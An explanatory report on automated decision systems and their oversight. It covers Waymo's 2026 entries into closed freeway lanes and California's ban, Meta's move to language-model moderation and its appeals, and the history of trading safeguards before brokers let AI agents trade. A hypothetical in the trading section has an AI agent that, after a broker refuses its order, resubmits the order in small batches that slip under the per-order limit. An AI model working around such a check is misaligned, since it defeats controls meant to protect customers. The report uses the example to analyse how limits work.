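Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides there in November 2025, as Paoletto reported. Construction zones are difficult because temporary cones and signs override the painted lines that cars normally follow, and because people are on foot beside fast traffic.

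In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one incident in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the construction area.

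Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in one of them. Slade told a local television station that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, then accelerated down the construction lane at 70 mph. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they couldn't reach anyone at Waymo and "felt completely helpless." The car eventually stopped in a residential neighborhood, and Waymo offered them three free rides.

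Waymo gave regulators two possible causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, when avoiding merging traffic, it might treat the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place to go. The second fault is harder to fix than it looks, because engineers can't simply reduce the weight the software gives to merging traffic.

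Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 cars. According to the amended NHTSA filing of July 2, new software made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority than other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone, which addresses part of Slade's complaint.

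According to the filing, Waymo resumed freeway operations starting June 25, but on July 29 Holt (2026) reported their return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A gradual return would explain the gap. Waymo had found a fault, taken the cars off freeways, changed the software and told the regulator. Someone who trusts track records could reasonably have counted that as the system working.

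### The November order

The repair didn't stop Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. They did so eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11–19 | 6, around Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
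| May 18 | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and updated the software |
| October 1 – November 6 | 8 | Waymo updated the software again on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | California banned driverless freeway operation on November 11, and Waymo paused it in other states |

In one of the autumn incidents, on November 5, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

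The DMV's order took effect on November 11 and became public six days later. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety," citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that Groveman stressed the earlier restrictions and repairs after May 18, which had not prevented the new incidents. Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

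The ban didn't affect Waymo's city service, which was still making over half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In 2023, the DMV had suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations, but this time it withdrew only the permission to drive on freeways, where the problems had occurred. That is roughly what one would expect if a good average safety record settles the broad dispute about whether the cars belong on the road but leaves narrower disputes open.

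On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other was filed because the cars didn't always stay stopped when an officer directing traffic at an intersection signaled by hand. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed. As of November 30, it had no remedy for the closed-lane problem beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

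Waymo may have become more tolerant of a familiar problem, as NASA did with burned O-rings. It restricted freeway driving after six entries in April and began a national pause after seven in May. In the autumn, its cars kept using freeways after eight entries, until the state stepped in. But those eight entries were spread over five weeks, whereas the seven in May came on a single day, and the fleet had grown. Waymo was also still changing the software. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes." The three further entries came three days later. To tell whether Waymo had become more tolerant, an outsider would need to know what its safety committee discussed in October and whether it had a number of entries in mind for stopping.

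### How a safer fleet can be dangerous in one place

After the November recalls, a Waymo spokesperson said that "the data confirms that we're making roads safer." The company's claim and the state's finding can both be right. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives a billion miles, a million of them beside freeway closures. Human drivers would have one injury crash per million miles on any of these roads, while the fleet has 0.17 on ordinary roads and 10 beside closures.

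| Where | Miles | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 999 million | 999 | 170 |
| Beside freeway closures | 1 million | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1 billion | 1,000 | 180 |

The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but beside closures it is ten times as dangerous as they are. If engineers brought it up to the human standard there, its total would fall from 180 crashes to 171, and the overall reduction would rise only from 82% to 83%. An analyst watching the total would probably not notice the difference, because a count of 180 can easily vary by 13 or so from chance alone.

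Waymo's real average is even less informative about freeways than the table implies. The analysis covered driving through June 2026, but public freeway rides started only in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026. Even by November 2026, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Most of the 270 million miles must have been on other roads.

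The lack of collisions in closed lanes is only slightly reassuring. For 11 entries without a collision, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 24% on the chance that an entry ends in a collision, a risk that would be unacceptable at highway speed among road workers. Even this bound is generous, because three of the entries happened on the same day and may have had the same cause.

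A better argument for Waymo is that people drive into construction zones too. Crashes in these zones kill hundreds of people in the United States every year. The DMV's published reasons don't give a comparable rate for human drivers, so Waymo's cars may enter closed lanes less often than the average driver does. But the standard Britain has chosen for self-driving cars is a careful driver, who would hardly ever enter a closed lane.

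However, Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in thousands, whereas one person who drives through a line of cones is weak evidence about what other drivers will do. Waymo's cars can also all meet the same badly marked closure on the same night. Five made the same kind of mistake in Phoenix on April 19, and seven did in the Bay Area on May 18. A regulator can therefore reasonably call the hazard imminent after a handful of incidents. Shared software also means that one successful repair could fix the whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers.

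### What the ban might cost

The invented fleet also shows why a freeway ban could do harm. Suppose 50 million of its billion miles are on freeways, including the million beside closures. On those 50 million miles, the fleet would have about 18 injury crashes, 10 of them beside closures, while human drivers would have 50. If the regulator banned the fleet from freeways and all its passengers drove themselves instead, there would be nine fewer injury crashes beside closures but 32 more overall.

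In practice, many passengers would stay with the fleet and take a slower route through the city, so the effect on safety would depend on how safe the cars are on surface streets. The calculation also assumes that the fleet is as safe on an open freeway as it is elsewhere, which Waymo's average doesn't establish. Still, a regulator who considers only the closures could easily make the roads more dangerous. This is a smaller-scale version of the doctors' argument for robotaxis.

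A narrower restriction that allowed the cars on freeways but kept them away from closures would be better if it worked. Waymo tried versions of this, taking steps after the April incidents to improve awareness of closures and making operational changes by July to help cars avoid planned construction zones, but more cars still drove into closures. A car can't reliably avoid a closure it doesn't recognize, so a ban on freeways may have been the narrowest restriction the DMV could count on.

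The extra risk from the fault also falls on the crews working beside closures, while passengers get a faster trip and most road users benefit from fewer crashes. A road worker could accept every number in the table and still object to bearing ten times the risk so that other people's risk can fall. For people who see autonomy as a matter of authority, this objection would remain even if total injuries were as low as possible. It loses much of its force once workers beside closures are at least as safe as they were with human drivers.

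### What replaced disengagements

California's April 2026 rules changed what companies must report. The California DMV says the rules focus on new measures, including system failures, immobilizations (cars that stop and can't continue) and hard braking. They also expand collision reporting and require companies to report miles traveled, which are needed to convert incident counts into rates.

Each new measure captures something that disengagements couldn't once the safety driver was gone. Immobilizations cover stoppages such as a car blocking a fire engine, or Waymo's cars stopping at intersections during a San Francisco power outage. Hard braking can reveal near misses. But each measure also has its own gap.

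| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Situations where the software or the test driver ended automated driving | Mistakes by a car with no driver |
| Collisions | Physical harm, and how often it happens per mile | A blocked ambulance, or a closed lane entered without a crash |
| System failures | Faults that stop the equipment from working properly | A car in working order that misreads the road |
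| Immobilizations | Cars stuck in traffic or in the way of emergency crews | A car that keeps moving when it should stop |
| Hard braking | Sudden surprises and near misses | A car that never detects the danger and so never brakes |

Slade's ride on May 18 could have gone unrecorded in nearly all of these reports. There was no safety driver to take over, and he reported no crash. The software may have been running normally when it chose the wrong lane. The car sped up where it should have braked. An immobilization report might have recorded the residential street where it finally stopped, but not the construction lane.

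Hard braking is also ambiguous, because the log entry is the same whether a car rightly brakes for a child or needlessly brakes for a plastic bag. Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with safety monitors. A company under pressure to reduce its count of hard-braking events might make its cars slower to brake, which would be worse than leaving them unchanged.

The measure that mattered in November was simpler than the earlier ones: the number of times a car entered a closed lane. It came from Waymo's internal reviews and its filings with the federal regulator, and a passenger's account to a television station also helped. The new measure catches a real failure that the earlier ones could miss, so adopting it would count as learning. But someone had to notice the failure before anyone knew to count it, and the next unexpected failure will probably need a new measure too.

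The number of entries should also be compared with the number of closures the cars encountered. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's cars would have made nearly 3 million trips between October 1 and November 9, so 11 entries is about one per 260,000 trips. But most trips never go near a closed freeway lane, so this rate doesn't show how well the cars handle closures. They would have gotten about 1% of closures wrong if they encountered 1,000 in that time, or 11% if they encountered 100. Waymo could make the argument much clearer by publishing how many closures its cars encountered and how many they handled correctly.

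Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their intended operating conditions before it can return to California's freeways. The DMV has published neither a timetable nor a passing standard. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. Any substantial change to the software would weaken the evidence already collected. Simulation and staged closures on a test track could supply many of the trials, though staged closures are likely to have more neatly placed cones than real ones.

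For now, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so the number of takeovers is again a useful measure, at least near construction zones.

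## Content moderation and wrongful removals

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it doesn't need anyone's permission to let software remove posts from them, whereas Waymo needed California's permission to drive on freeways. When a post or account is removed by mistake, the user has already lost something, but a robotaxi can enter a closed lane without hurting anyone.

### How a threshold divides the mistakes

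Moderation software commonly scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, then removes the post if the score is high enough. Suppose a platform's software checks a million posts, 2,800 of which contain real threats. The platform can raise or lower the score required for removal.

| Confidence needed for removal | Posts removed | Removed wrongly | Threats left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 30 | 1,830 |
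| 80% | 2,000 | 180 | 980 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 530 | 330 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% catches another 850 threats, but 150 more people lose a post that broke no rule. Someone who receives threats would probably want a 60% threshold, and a comedian whose jokes sound violent would want 95%. A better model can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, but the platform still has to choose a threshold for it.

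A more accurate model can also leave more people with a grievance if the platform uses it to remove more posts. At the 80% setting, 9% of removals are wrong. Suppose a new model gets only 6% wrong, so the platform has it police insults as well as threats. If removals then rise from 2,000 to 5,000, wrongful removals rise from 180 to 300.

The comparison changes if human moderators were already removing the other 3,000 posts and getting 9% of them wrong. In that case there were 450 wrongful removals before, and the new model has prevented 150. An outsider therefore has to know whether the software is taking over decisions that people used to make or making decisions that nobody made before. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that removing more content at the same accuracy means removing more of it by mistake.

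### Meta's changes of direction

In the spring of 2020, Facebook sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more heavily on software. Other platforms did much the same. York and McSherry (2026) recall that their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded by calling for automated moderation to be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. The automation has remained in use, as they acknowledge in their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

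Meta cut back its automated moderation in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's filters would require "much higher confidence before taking down content," in a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. The filters would still scan for illegal and high-severity material, but Meta would wait for someone to report lesser violations. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every 10 removals may have been mistakes.

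Meta turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one layer of review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), this halved enforcement mistakes in the United States within a few months. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. However, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content.

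Meta changed direction again in March 2026, announcing that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years (Meta, 2026). It promised to deploy them once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, but didn't say by how much or for how long they would have to do so. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

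By June, language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that the Financial Times' sources thought the main motive was to help pay for Meta's large AI investments, which Meta denies.

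These reversals are less contradictory than they look. Older classifiers struggled with satire and changing slang, and Meta argues that language models handle both better. A company can sensibly take work away from a poor system and later give it to a good one, provided it can show that the new system is good.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence is that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The figures come from Meta's own tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A longer version of the claim, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), adds that the 13% is an average. It omits the sample size, the languages covered, who decided what counted as a mistake, and whether the human reviewers were typical or unusually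 careful.

If the 13% refers to the share of removals that are wrong, users would benefit slightly. Suppose human reviewers remove 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly. Models that found 10% more violations would correctly remove 99 posts instead of 90. If their error rate were 13% lower, at 8.7% of removals, they would wrongly remove about 9.4 posts. Wrongful removals would therefore fall by roughly 6% if the models only took over the reviewers' work. But they would rise if Meta also gave the models enough new work to increase total removals by more than about 15%, since 1 ÷ 0.87 is about 1.15.

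A good average can hide poor results in the hardest cases, as with robotaxis near freeway closures. Suppose people make mistakes equally often on all kinds of posts. Models that made 20% fewer mistakes than people on nine-tenths of the posts, and 50% more on the remaining tenth, would still make 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). If the difficult tenth were political satire or posts in Romanian, the people who wrote them would be worse off. Meta employees have complained of roughly this pattern, saying the systems handle nuance badly, particularly outside English. Publishing the results by language and type of violation would show whether they are right.

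Meta has been more open about its overall accuracy. It publishes "precision," the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people estimate this share by rechecking a sample of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The improvement on Instagram is substantial, but the totals don't show how much of it came from language models.

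Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in 10 removals, and at less than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced. The second figure makes a mistake seem unlikely to an ordinary user, but the first is more relevant to someone deciding whether to appeal a removed post.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the company is also starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains. In its next report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Some of that drop could come from the new measurement method. A few months earlier, Meta had said that better training for human reviewers made nudity on Instagram appear to increase by changing how they labeled samples. An outside auditor could check whether the new method affected the Facebook figures by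 having people relabel the samples the AI had judged.

### Errors during two elections

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was running for reelection in October 2026 when his campaign accused Meta of favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, the campaign told Brazil's electoral court that Meta's automatic translation had changed a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" to "future president." It also alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. A Brazilian newspaper reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

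Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating Lula and Bolsonaro unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had been unfair to him too. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of about $98,000 a day, and prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. Meta could not have shown equal treatment with an overall error rate, because 20 mistaken restrictions produce the same rate whether they are split evenly or 19 of them affect one candidate.

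In the United States, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a protest coalition, on October 17, the coalition's national day of action. The account went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time for about 90 minutes, and its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity on the account. The next day, it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Meta also blamed its automated systems for wrongly taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

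These cases are weak evidence about whether language models judge posts better than people. One of the Brazilian complaints was about translation, and Meta's second explanation for the No Kings suspension involved network security. Presidents and national movements also get press coverage that other users don't, so a few prominent errors can't show that errors became more common. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from more people reporting takedowns to the group.

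The cases do show how much the timing of an error can matter. A 90-minute suspension is a nuisance for most accounts, but for a coalition promoting early voting on its busiest day, it could defeat the purpose of having the account, and restoring the page afterwards can't undo that. Precision covers pieces of content, not whole accounts, so it may not count such a suspension at all, and if it does, the suspension counts the same as the loss of a holiday photo.

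### Bans that nobody would review

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta told her she had broken its fraud rules and that it would delete the accounts. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she couldn't request another review. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organization in New York, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts both cases from a New York Times investigation.

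A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools, not its new models, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defense of the new models, but it doesn't address the complaint about appeals, which the Hansons would have had whichever program banned them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

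Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then bought a subscription that she thought included human support, but got another chatbot, which told her she had reached her limit of support interactions. Meta hasn't said publicly which rule she broke, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban was a mistake, and Ault had no way to find out the reason for it even if it was justified.

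The account bans also suggest that complaints can persist even when error rates fall. By early July 2025, a petition about wrongful bans and the lack of human support had gathered 25,500 signatures, while Meta was reporting far fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States. The comparison is rough, because the signatures came from several countries and Meta's figures covered only the United States. But the signatories also wanted human support, which those figures didn't measure.

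People who did reach a human reviewer often had help. Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she got her accounts back only after the New York Times intervened. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The company can evidently provide quick human review, but an English teacher in Portugal is much less likely to get it than a presidential candidate.

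Meta may also have fewer people to do this work. In May 2026 it cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the integrity teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Employees told the Guardian in November that moderation now depended on "skeleton teams," some half their former size, and that whole teams were gone. One said that even people with a contact at Meta now found it hard to reach someone who could help. The employees were anonymous, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs to software may judge it harshly. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures and said that users could appeal, but it didn't address how many people are left to hear appeals. Having fewer moderators would also make it harder to return work to people if the models failed.

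### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board, whose authority Lazar doubts because Meta created it, has generally supported the move to language models while asking for more scrutiny. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to horrifying material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, urged Meta to publish its test results, and called for independent oversight whether people or machines moderate.

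In June, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent account ban, after a referral from Meta. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban because the account had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta had left the threats up until the journalist complained to employees she knew. A lower rate of wrongful removals would not have helped her, because her complaint was about posts Meta had failed to remove.

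More than 750 people commented on the case, most of them about their own bans. Many said that Meta had never explained the ban or that they couldn't appeal it, and some believed that no person had been involved even in the appeal. In response, the board said that all platforms should tell banned users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them give written reasons for an appeal, and prioritize human review in edge cases.

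The board's powers are much narrower than its principles. It made no formal recommendations in the June case because it treated it as a pilot, and its charter doesn't let it take cases about account bans directly from users. In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study using early access to Meta's new system. The study could provide the independent check that outsiders lack, but the access is confidential, so much will depend on what the board can publish. In December the board took a second account case, concerning an Instagram profile that displayed Romanian fascists. A human reviewer made the original decision, so the case may reveal little about automated bans.

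### Who decides the appeal

Much of the argument has moved from removals to appeals. Many people now accept that software will make most first decisions, since nobody could read everything posted on Facebook, but they disagree more about what happens when the software is wrong. In March, Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals of account bans. That could mean that a person reads every appeal, or that people design the system and examine a small sample.

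Under Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms other than the smallest must let users complain, free of charge, about removals and account suspensions for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. The law therefore lets software make the first decision alone, but not decide the appeal. It also requires platforms to give reasons for a removal and to disclose whether they used automation.

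Human appeals can correct wrongful removals even if Meta's models make fewer mistakes than people. An appeal can add information, such as evidence that a hacker posted the material, and a person is likely to make different mistakes from the model. Suppose the invented platform's 180 wrongly removed users all appeal. A reviewer who recognized 80% of the mistakes would leave 36 uncorrected, while rerunning a model prone to the same mistakes might catch 20% and leave 144. Supporters of automation can object that human reviewers could introduce new errors, which would be a serious problem if they simply repeated the original decision with the same information.

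Cost is a stronger objection. If a platform removed two million posts a day and users appealed 5% of the removals, it would face 100,000 appeals. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 hours a day, or about 1,200 people working seven-hour shifts. A company of Meta's size could pay for that, but spammers could flood the system with automated appeals. Account recovery also needs safeguards against impostors. In May, hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A platform could reasonably reserve its most careful human review for bans on long-standing accounts, where a mistake harms the user most and the account's history helps to show who owns it.

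The European rule could still fail in practice. A reviewer who accepted the software's recommendation every time might satisfy the wording. Such a reviewer might also catch little, as paid testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands. Hanson's case could test the rule, because she was living in Portugal when Meta refused her appeal. If no qualified person supervised that decision, it would appear to break the rule, but the press accounts don't establish who, if anyone, reviewed it.

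Appeals also affect how outsiders judge the original removals. In 2025 Meta reported that users were appealing less and that it was restoring less content, which fits its claim to be making fewer mistakes. Those numbers would also fall if people gave up on appealing or if the system wrongly rejected their appeals. A regulator could tell the difference by having independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of rejected appeals.

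## Trading and who answers for an agent's orders

A mistaken stock trade is harder to undo than Meta's mistaken removal of a post, because someone on the other side of the trade has usually bought or sold in good faith. Exchanges and regulators have therefore had to decide in advance who bears the loss when a program sends a bad order, and they have been arguing about it for longer than anyone who oversees coding agents or robotaxis.

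### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives. Their joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, traced much of the plunge to one large order.

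At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that set the pace of sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

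At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price steadied. Many stocks kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

The seller's program had worked as instructed, so knowing it was reliable didn't settle who was to blame. The exchange objected to the report's emphasis on one order. In 2015, American prosecutors partly blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, who had tried to move prices by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. The cause is still disputed, but regulators could agree on trading halts as a remedy because a halt works the same way whatever started the fall.

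### Halts and price bands

That June, exchanges began pausing trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, and in 2013 they started replacing those pauses with price bands. An exchange takes a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and refuses trades too far from it. For a large company, the band is normally 5% either way, so a stock averaging $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

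On August 24, 2015, the price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Critics complained that the halts made some funds harder to price because traders couldn't see what the shares those funds held were worth. The exchanges kept the bands but changed how they calculate the starting price and reopen trading, which is fairly clear evidence that they learned from the event. In March 2020 the 7% rule stopped the whole market four times, and the SEC made the market-wide halts permanent two years later.

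A badly chosen threshold can do harm. China introduced market-wide trading halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016, and the market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the system that week.

After the flash crash, exchanges also had to decide which trades to cancel. They canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the stock had been trading shortly before. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price could not get the sale canceled. The SEC then approved more specific cancellation rules, and two years later the trading firm Knight Capital badly needed those rules to be interpreted generously.

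### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled a large share of ordinary investors' stock orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight updated its order-sending software in late July 2012, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once turned that function on.

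When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders without keeping track of how many had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

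Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached $2 million in about one second.

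The New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight had to absorb most of the loss. It agreed to a merger before the end of the year. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight had to answer for the orders even though nobody there had intended them and the software had presumably handled an enormous number of earlier orders correctly.

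### How a pre-trade check works

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, partly because some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges through the broker's connection without any checks. A broker that provides such a connection must now have automatic controls that refuse orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so the customer can't decide whether they run.

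Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to buy 100 shares of an $80 stock, and the agent orders 10,000 by mistake. The broker allows at most $25,000 per order and $100,000 in any five minutes, so it refuses the order. The agent then tries again in batches of 250 shares.

| Order | Value | $25,000 order limit | $100,000 five-minute limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | $800,000 | Over | Over | Refused |
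| Five batches of 250 | $20,000 each | Within | Reaches $100,000 | Sent |
| Sixth batch of 250 | $20,000 | Within | Would reach $120,000 | Refused |

The customer now owns 1,250 shares instead of 100. The checks prevented an $800,000 mistake but allowed a $100,000 one because they test only whether an order exceeds a limit, not whether the customer wanted it. Tighter limits would catch more mistakes but also refuse more orders that customers intend to place. If the agent had traded from an account holding only $10,000 in cash, the broker would have refused even the first batch, which is a good argument for giving an agent its own small account.

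### A rule that failed

The CFTC tried to go further in derivatives markets. Its Regulation AT, proposed in November 2015, would have required pre-trade controls and made many firms that trade by algorithm register with the agency. It would also have made them keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena.

The source code provision drew the strongest opposition. Trading firms said that their code was their most valuable secret and that the government might not keep it safe from hackers. Supporters could point to cases like Knight's, in which the code was at fault. A 2016 revision would have required the commissioners to approve any request for code, but opponents still wanted the government to need a subpoena. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions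 from electronic trading.

That dispute stopped because one side gave up, and nobody had shown whether inspecting code would prevent crashes. Other arguments from the same period were settled with better evidence.

| Question | Where the argument stands |
|---|---|
| Should exchanges halt trading automatically? | Largely settled in the United States, after repeated use |
| How wide should the price bands be, and at what hours should they apply? | Contested, with occasional changes |
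| Must someone check an order before it reaches an exchange? | Settled by the market access rule |
| How tight should a broker's limits be? | Left to each broker, and argued case by case after a failure |
| Should regulators be able to inspect trading code without a subpoena? | Dropped without an answer |

Disputes in this field have settled best where a rule set a number or named a responsible firm. A cleaner trading record did much less to end them. Both of the settled rules limit the damage a program can do and specify who has to enforce the limit, without requiring anyone to judge whether the program is good.

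### Outside agents in retail accounts

In 2026, several brokers that serve ordinary investors began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. On May 27, Robinhood, which has roughly 29 million customers, opened its platform to agents such as Claude and ChatGPT, which could research stocks and place orders once a customer linked them. eToro, Public and Coinbase also allow customers to connect agents, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

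In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) described a separate account for the agent, which could spend only the money the customer put there. The customer gets a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Under the early limits in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent could trade stocks but couldn't sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall in price. It could also simulate an order before placing it and receive warnings. The agent can see much more than it can trade, including all the customer's Robinhood accounts, balances and past transactions, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

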